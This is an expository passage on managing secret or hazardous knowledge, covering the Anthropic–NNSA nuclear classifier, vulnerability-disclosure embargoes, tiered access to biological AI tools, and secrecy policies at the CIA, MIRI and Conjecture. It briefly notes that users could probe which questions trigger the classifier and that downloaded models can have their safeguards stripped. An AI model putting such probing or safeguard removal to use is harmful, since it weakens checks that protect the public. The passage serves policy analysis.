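Sometimes two groups have to work together although neither may give its material to anyone else, including an intermediary. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, knows what sort of questions someone trying to build one might ask, and much of this knowledge is classified. The AI company Anthropic has its customers' conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and is supposed to keep them private. The two wanted to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations on nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones.

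Anthropic described the work in August 2025. After testing Claude for about a year, specialists from the agency wrote a list of warning signs that was safe enough for Anthropic's engineers to read, and the engineers built the classifier from it. They tested it on several hundred made-up messages so that they didn't have to show the agency any real ones. Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying messages and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of about 96%.

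These are the company's own figures, from a small test on invented messages. If 100 of the messages were harmless and the classifier flagged none, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, or 3,000 false alarms in every 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. Anthropic also said that in real use the classifier had flagged some harmless conversations about events in the news, which a second check cleared.

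The agency's list works like the part of an intelligence report below the tear line, since it gives the conclusions without the classified reasons for them. The engineers can still see from it what the agency worries about, and users can learn some of this too if they can tell which questions set off the classifier.

A government can also run the tests itself. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) mentions an October 2024 US memorandum that provided for voluntary classified tests of AI models alongside unclassified ones. In a classified test, officials can keep their questions secret and tell the company only the result, but the company's engineers may then struggle to correct a fault they are not allowed to see.

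Pistillo and Stix want AI companies to report early signs of dangerous capabilities to government AI safety institutes before releasing a model. The closer a capability came to an agreed limit, the more strictly the institutes would protect the report, classifying it if necessary. They would also share reports with foreign institutes that could protect them equally well. Each institute would become an intermediary between competing companies, which would make it a very attractive target for spies.

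### Deadlines and early notice

Horvitz's team took its procedure from computer security, after asking Microsoft's security staff for advice. Temporary secrecy is routine in that field. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and keeps quiet until the maker has fixed it or a deadline has passed.

Without a deadline, a software maker would have little reason to hurry to fix a flaw that nobody else knew about. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If a maker releases a fix in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University acts as an intermediary when one flaw affects many makers,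 and its usual deadline is 45 days.

A long embargo is risky because somebody else may find the flaw in the meantime, while the people who rely on the product don't know to protect themselves. Suppose that thieves have a 2% chance each month of discovering the lock laboratory's method independently. Over the six months it takes to develop a repair, the chance is about 11% (1 − 0.98⁶). If the embargo also covers the year it takes to fit the new pin, the chance over the full 18 months is about 30%. The laboratory could warn owners once the repair is ready, but it would then have to accept that some thieves will use the method before every lock has been repaired.

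The more people who need early notice, the harder it is to keep an embargo. In June 2017 researchers told processor makers about two serious flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre. Chip makers, operating system makers and companies that run large data centres were all involved in the repairs, and they agreed to announce the flaws together on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them making large, hurried changes to one part of the operating system. By early January several people had worked out roughly what was wrong without needing a leak, because the harmless-looking repair pointed to the flaws. The companies had to announce them on 3 January.

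The same case raised the question of who should get early notice. Intel, one of the chip makers, told some large customers before the announcement but did not tell the US government. It said it had followed normal practice, which is to tell those who can help with a fix. American officials objected that some of these customers were Chinese companies, which might have passed the news to their government.

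Recipients of early notice sometimes abuse it. Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws shortly before it releases fixes, so that they can protect their customers sooner. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese company from this programme for breaking its secrecy agreement, after attack code appeared online. The expulsion came too late to contain the code, but it gave the other members a reason to be careful. A one-off scheme can't deter recipients this way, because they have no future access to lose.

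In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, it announces the affected product and the deadline but no technical details. This is meant to help companies that build the product into their own, since they also have to prepare repairs. Attackers also learn where to look, as they did from Google's announcement of its quantum circuits. The risk is probably smaller here, because people already assume that large programs contain undiscovered flaws, and naming a program with millions of lines of code doesn't narrow the search much.

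### Proposals of 2026 for managed access

An embargo suits a flaw that somebody can repair. It doesn't suit an AI tool that helps design viruses for gene therapy, because the tool will be useful and possibly dangerous for as long as it works. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose lasting restrictions for such tools. They wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit organisation, and based the proposal on six case studies, 15 further interviews and a workshop. They sort tools into four levels of risk:

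| Risk level | Example | Who may have the whole model | Who may use it on the developer's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A general model of many organisms' genes or proteins, not tested by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus common in gene therapy | The same, if they have a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
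| 4, high | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens and tested against new experiments | The same, if a specific project requires it | The same, if they have a reason to use it |

Above the lowest level, the last column allows one step more access than the column before it, because the developer keeps control of a model that runs on its own computers. The developer can watch for unusual requests and block users. Once people have downloaded the whole model, they can remove its safeguards and copy it, and nobody can take it back. Carter and Butchello argue that hosting a model can even widen access, since many scientists lack the computers or skill to run it themselves.

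The checks get stricter as the risk rises. For the basic standard, the developer confirms an email address and a link to a relevant institution. To confirm that someone has a reason to use the tool, the developer might also hold a video call or look at an identity document, and check that the person has published research or works for a suitable company. To confirm a specific project, the developer needs evidence such as a grant, or a conversation with someone else at the institution.

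Such checks favour people at rich and well-known universities. Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible rules for scientists at new or poor institutions, particularly in developing countries, and one wanted a person rather than a program to assess the evidence. But flexible rules take more work to apply and are easier to cheat.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) also relies on institutions to answer for their users, but it proposes that checks continue after users are admitted. Software would examine the tool's output, and users would be monitored for behaviour that didn't fit their declared research. The proposal needs no new laws, but it would let the host see a great deal of unpublished work, which a company with its own secrets might refuse.

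In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an academic at the University of Virginia who sits on promotion committees praises Carter and Butchello's framework but doubts that university laboratories will adopt it. Promotion committees took years to recognise open software, and most would give no credit for a model released under restrictions. The laboratory would also have to pay to host the model long after its grant ended. This seems a serious objection, because academic laboratories build many of the newest models. Carter and Butchello partly anticipate it by asking funders to provide cheap computing for developers who manage access, which would help with the costs but would not help researchers get promoted.

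Other researchers propose restricting the data that models learn from. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* summarises a proposal by Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues, published in *Science* in February 2026, for five Biosecurity Data Levels modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. The strictest controls would apply to new data that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people or how it escapes immunity. Two large biological models did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers had left out data on viruses, which is some evidence that the restrictions would work. It is still undecided how much data to cover, and Jaime Yassif of NTI asks whether restricting data on human pathogens would be enough or whether the controls would have to reach much further.

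An epidemic would be the hardest test of restricting access to data. Laboratories around the world would want the most hazardous data at once, and a committee that normally took three weeks over each request would hold up work on vaccines. It could approve some laboratories in advance, but nobody knows where the next outbreak will start, and the nearest laboratory may be one that the committee has never heard of.

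## Standing secrecy rules, their costs and outside checks

Many organisations keep secrets for decades under rules that, unlike an embargo, have no planned end date. Suppose the lock laboratory finishes its repair and goes on to study other locks. Its secrecy rule protected owners while their doors were vulnerable. Ten years later, the same rule may keep anyone from finding out that two of the laboratory's repairs don't work, and the people who decide what to release are the ones who would have to admit the failures.

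### Kantrowitz's argument

In *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz (1989) argued that in a long peacetime rivalry, a democracy gains more from openness about military technology than its adversaries do. He made an exception for secrets such as the positions of submarines. Kantrowitz, an engineering professor who had once headed an industrial research laboratory, admitted that researchers start out biased towards openness.

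Kantrowitz argued that technology advances when people try unexpected ideas and eliminate errors, and that secrecy hinders both. Someone with a new idea usually has to win support outside the organisation first, which is much harder in a secret project. People can correct ordinary errors without embarrassing anyone powerful, but "cherished" errors are ones that powerful people want to keep for reasons of money, politics or prestige. In open science, opponents attack these errors in journals and at meetings, whereas in a secret project the dispute becomes a political battle that the stronger side wins whether or not it is right. Kantrowitz thought this mattered most for ambitious projects, since small improvements need little new knowledge. *Secret Innovation* claims that secrecy helps risky projects, but only in their early phase, so both arguments could be right about different stages.

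He also thought that secrecy gradually corrupts an organisation. Employees see colleagues use it to hide waste or win promotion without being caught, and start to do the same. Because this takes time to spread, a new organisation set up in an emergency can benefit from secrecy for a few years. He explained the secret successes of the Second World War this way, and was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the United States had entered the war with an old and corrupted secrecy system.

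Kantrowitz's remedy was to fund open research by people with no access to the secret work. One of his examples was cryptography, where the NSA had objected to open research by a handful of mathematicians, partly because it might show other countries that their codes were weak. He inferred that the agency expected those countries' secret services to miss what a few outsiders would find. If so, American secret services might be missing things too.

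Open research of this kind doesn't require telling anyone else the secret. But researchers can still discover the same thing independently and publish it, as Schrottenloher did with quantum circuits like Google's. Such publication is tolerable for codes, which people can replace, but much less so for pathogens.

The forum post *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* calls the essay broadly convincing but short on examples and sources. It also asks why private companies, which usually develop products in secret, don't decay in the same way. One possible reason is that customers eventually test their products.

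A commenter on the post makes the strongest objection. He accepts that secrecy does harm but sees no proof that the harm grows over time. The NSA and many defence contractors have done secret work for decades, and they did not look dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important method of attacking codes, years before it appeared in the open literature. The post's author agreed that whether the harm grows was probably the main uncertainty.

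A simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose that secrecy brings a benefit of *b* a year and costs *c* a year at first, and that the yearly cost rises by *d* each year. The rule stops being worthwhile after

$$t = \frac{b-c}{d}$$

years. With *b* = 10, *c* = 4 and *d* = 0.5, this happens after 12 years. The losses from then on take another 12 years to cancel the earlier gains, so an organisation that judged the rule by its whole record would keep it twice as long as it should. If *d* is zero, the rule never expires. Nobody has measured *d* for a real organisation, and doing so would be difficult because, as the post points out, organisations may publicise their early successes and keep their later decline secret.

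### Codeword compartments

Some of the compartments in the 1977 CIA critique were already decades old, so it gives some evidence about lasting rules. The badge letters showing which compartments an employee belonged to had become status symbols, and some employees collected clearances for their own sake. Ambitious analysts took exclusion as a challenge and got what they wanted through friends instead of official channels. Some people also trusted information more simply because it came with a codeword. Codewords did have a deterrent effect, since few employees would have dared to take codeword papers home. But the critique concluded that, on balance, the psychological effects seemed to weaken security.

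The agencies also lost analysis they might otherwise have had. When North Korea seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* in 1968, most analysts had not known the ship was in the area. An analyst who noticed something odd about North Korean naval movements would therefore have had little reason to raise the alarm. Basic information about lasers lay unused in the agencies' files until somebody made a determined effort to find it. Some analysts who could have used satellite photographs didn't ask for them because they didn't know what was available.

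The critique does not count such losses, which would be hard to do because unwritten analyses leave no record. A warning analyst it quotes thought a missing report might matter little from day to day but could be disastrous when an enemy was preparing a surprise attack. An organisation could therefore work under a harmful rule for years before noticing the harm.

Nobody was in a good position to judge whether a compartment was justified. Any agency could set one up and had the final say over who saw its contents. Few people, if any, knew how many compartments existed. Critics often accused the NSA of restricting information because it was important, even when the source was not especially sensitive. Officials usually removed information from a compartment only when somebody noticed a harmless item and asked, but the analysts who most needed the information could not ask because they could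 not see it. The critique recommended a compulsory annual review and a requirement that the Director of Central Intelligence approve any new compartment that kept information from other agencies.

These findings support Kantrowitz's claim that secrecy has hidden costs. They don't show that the costs were growing, because the critique doesn't compare the compartments of 1977 with those of earlier decades.

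### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep most results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), by its executive director Nate Soares, explains the reasons for this policy.

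MIRI was trying to clarify basic concepts about how to direct powerful AI systems towards chosen goals, and Soares thought it very hard to predict where a clearer concept might lead. It might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that tracks rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster. MIRI could safely publish a concept like that. Or it might resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of programs that recognise pictures of cats, although the theory can't do this by itself.

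Soares also wanted researchers to think without first judging whether each idea was safe to publish. He wrote that many of them, himself included, flinched away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet considered. They reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions in closed rooms and at retreats. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether it was safe to release. Soares added that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time and seemed to benefit few of them.

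He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, judge applicants, and work with people elsewhere who were studying the same problems. Donors would have less work to look at, and visitors and outside scholars would give less useful feedback.

The argument about freedom to think is plausible, and most critics of secrecy overlook this advantage of a closed group. However, the evidence for it is researchers' accounts of their own sessions. They might have felt freer without having better ideas, and Beren's objection applies here too, because the people most likely to say that an idea was wrong or old would never hear it. *On MIRI's new research directions*, a forum post, found the policy sensible for another reason, that it would help researchers concentrate. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios (*Breaking with tradition,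 AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018) that the policy would at least generate data about its consequences.

In 2021, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI until 2017, criticised the secrecy that preceded the announcement. She wrote that researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague might then have to reveal that a secret project existed. They were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. Companies often keep projects secret from most of their staff, and the rule guarded against a signaling hazard. But it could also cut researchers off from their colleagues' criticism, and it relied on one executive to notice every useful connection.

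The data Clark hoped for are hard to interpret. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee says that a research push of 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. The employee is much more positive about the institute's earlier mathematical work, whose ideas many people outside MIRI now use. MIRI had published a lot of that earlier work, but the work also addressed different problems, and ambitious research often fails even when it is public, so the contrast doesn't show that secrecy caused the later failure. Secrecy did make it harder for outsiders to learn from the failure or to judge whether they could have prevented it.

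MIRI (2024) announced in its strategy update that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It also planned to expand its research team to communicate its results better. The update doesn't mention the nondisclosure rule. MIRI has clearly moved away from the strategy that the rule served, but it is unclear whether the rule still applies to its research.

### Conjecture's written rules

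Conjecture, a London AI company, published its secrecy rules so that others could hold it to them and improve them. The *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up the development of powerful AI. It expressly excludes information that would only damage the company's reputation, which makes it harder for managers to use the rules to protect themselves.

The policy puts every project in one of three classes:

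| Class | Who may know | How a project leaves the class |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals | Every member and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as the staff of two organisations | Every member agrees to publish, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | The company avoids withdrawing it, because that rarely works and may attract attention |

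Each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and which facts they may discuss more widely. A coordinator knows about every project, and can therefore notice when two overlap and advise staff who aren't sure what they may say. Like a filter person, the coordinator is also the best single target for a spy. Connor Leahy, who ran the company, held this role, and three colleagues would succeed him in turn if necessary.

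Conjecture justified these limits by calculating how likely a group is to keep its secrets. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 74%. At 95% each it is 21%, and at 90% it is 4%. These assumptions are more pessimistic than Grimes's estimates. At his highest rate, 30 people would have about a 7% chance of exposing a secret in ten years, compared with 26% in Conjecture's most optimistic case. But Grimes counted only exposure to the public, while Conjecture also worried about an employee telling a partner or a friend.

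When Conjecture works with another organisation on a secret or private project, each side's coordinator has access to it. The two sides should also agree on at least one person they both trust to settle whether to publish. According to the policy, this arrangement depends mostly on reputation, since anyone who leaked would lose the trust of a small field. If three people at each organisation work on a joint project, adding two coordinators and one adjudicator raises the number who know about it from six to nine. But the coordinators can recognise when a partner's question touches on another of their own organisation's secrets.

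Projects become secret much more easily than they become public. Anyone may ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator must agree unless he can give a good reason to refuse. A single member can then block publication, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. The outsiders can stop the company from publishing something dangerous, but they cannot make it release something harmless.

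The policy tries to avoid some of the problems the CIA's researchers found. It states that access to a secret is not a sign of status, and that a junior engineer may know things a senior one does not. It also recognises that secrecy is emotionally hard on staff, because most of them were young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues and talked mostly about work. People who feel isolated are more likely to leak. Conjecture therefore considered, but did not promise, giving everyone some open work or letting a trusted friend know the general nature of a secret project without its details.

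The penalty for a deliberate leak is dismissal, and the coordinator also decides whether a leak was deliberate. If he is accused, his deputy decides. Members who know the secret can see how the decision was reached. The company might bring in outsiders for a case against its leader, but it did not commit to doing so. Under the policy, staff should also share secrets by speaking and avoid writing them down. This reduces the risk of theft but leaves later reviewers little evidence of why people made their decisions.

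Conjecture planned to review the rules every quarter, so they may have changed soon after publication. It is unclear whether any version is still in force.

### Unwritten rules in biosecurity

People who work under unwritten rules can't argue about what the rules are. Some biosecurity workers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, complain that newcomers can't learn what they are allowed to discuss. Senior people disagree about what is hazardous, and they can't easily explain their reasons without spreading the hazard, so newcomers copy their conclusions. Many concentrate on a few ideas that seem approved, such as stockpiling protective equipment or disinfecting air with ultraviolet light, and neglect other defences that might be just as safe to discuss.

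The same silence makes it hard to persuade outsiders. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each. They last only about five years, so maintaining the stockpile would cost about $8 billion a year. A government would want to know why cheaper masks wouldn't be enough, and a convincing answer would involve describing the sort of pathogen that the advocates prefer not to discuss.

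The complaint rests on the impressions of a few people, some of them anonymous, and one field's habits may not be typical. A grant-maker who replied to it said that much of the field's silence had nothing to do with hazards, and came instead from the time it takes to write things up or from organisations' worries about their relationships with donors and their public image. Organisations could reduce this kind of silence without settling what counts as an information hazard.

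The people who complained suggested a manual of what not to discuss, a phone line for newcomers' questions and a restricted online forum. A detailed manual would draw attention to the worst hazards, so it would have to describe only broad types of hazard. The phone line would expose each question to only one person, but that person would soon know many hazardous ideas. The forum would need the same checks on applicants as any other tiered-access scheme.

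### Reasons, reviewers and logs

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding when AI safety researchers may withhold part of their work. Navaie argues that without one, researchers can hide whatever they want by claiming it is hazardous.

A committee would consider each restriction. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the subject. Companies could use their own safety team in place of the expert if the knowledge was proprietary, but a named outside reviewer would still be compulsory for important safety claims. The committee would have to write down:

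1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how likely and how serious the harm would be;
3. whether editing the material or restricting access would reduce the risk;
4. how much to release, and to whom;
5. when, or under what condition, to reconsider.

The committee could not approve the restriction if any item was missing. If it did approve, a public log would record that something had been withheld, along with its general category, the level of release, the review date and the names of those who signed. Anyone could appeal to a second committee, at least half of whose members would have to be new. The proposal dates from July 2026, and there is no record yet of how it works in practice.

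Every check reveals something to somebody. Written reasons for secrecy are especially risky, because a good account of how to misuse a finding may be more useful to a thief than the finding itself. The lock laboratory could reduce this risk by describing the harm without the method. It might write that a burglar with cheap tools could open a common lock, that a repair should take six months and that fitting it will take another year, without naming the lock or the pin. The laboratory could keep the only copy of these reasons with the drawing, so that anyone able to steal them could already steal the drawing, which is more dangerous.

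A reviewer adds proportionally less exposure when more people already know the secret. If all 100 people at the laboratory know the method, a reviewer who learns everything on the first day raises the exposure by 1%. If only three people know, the reviewer raises it by a third. A reviewer who reads only the written reasons for a restriction adds much less exposure, but has to trust the people who wrote them, because the reviewer can't tell whether the restriction hides a danger or an embarrassment without seeing what it hides.

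An organisation with many secrets can compromise by letting the reviewer choose a few at random to inspect. Suppose it has 50 restrictions, ten of which protect only its managers. A reviewer who inspects five in full has a 69% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and never sees the other 45. This wouldn't work for a laboratory with only one secret, but the way it refuses review may be more informative. A laboratory that is worried about thieves should be willing to show its work to some critic who is discreet and has no use for the method, so one that rejects every critic is probably worried about criticism.

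A public log creates a signaling hazard. Thieves could learn roughly what to study and whom to threaten from an entry under "locks" signed by the country's leading expert on one mechanism. They could also learn from the entry's date when the laboratory had found something. Conjecture accepted a smaller version of this risk by keeping internal access documents, which it called a minor security hazard that it needed for coordination. The laboratory could make a public log safer by using broad categories, publishing all its entries together once a year and giving the signers' names only to an outside body. Navaie wants the names published so that the signers have a reputation to lose, and keeping them private would weaken that incentive.

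The log could also contain a hash of the written reasons combined with a long random number, which would be added to stop readers from testing guesses at the text. If the laboratory later released the reasons and the number, anyone could check that it had not rewritten the reasons. A public log would not suit a project whose existence is secret. If American physicists had announced in 1940 that they were withholding papers on fission, Flyorov could have learned of the secrecy without searching the journals.

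A review date reveals the least, provided that the laboratory uses the same interval for everything. If it published a special date 18 months away, thieves could guess how long they had before most doors were safe. The labour needed for reviews is a larger problem. The CIA's reference office distributed 444,870 compartmented reports in 1975. Reviewing that many each year, at ten minutes per report, would occupy about 40 people full-time, and they would need access to everything they reviewed. The CIA critique suggested releasing suitable photographs from their compartment in bulk, which needs far fewer readers but depends on somebody having already sorted the sensitive ones correctly.
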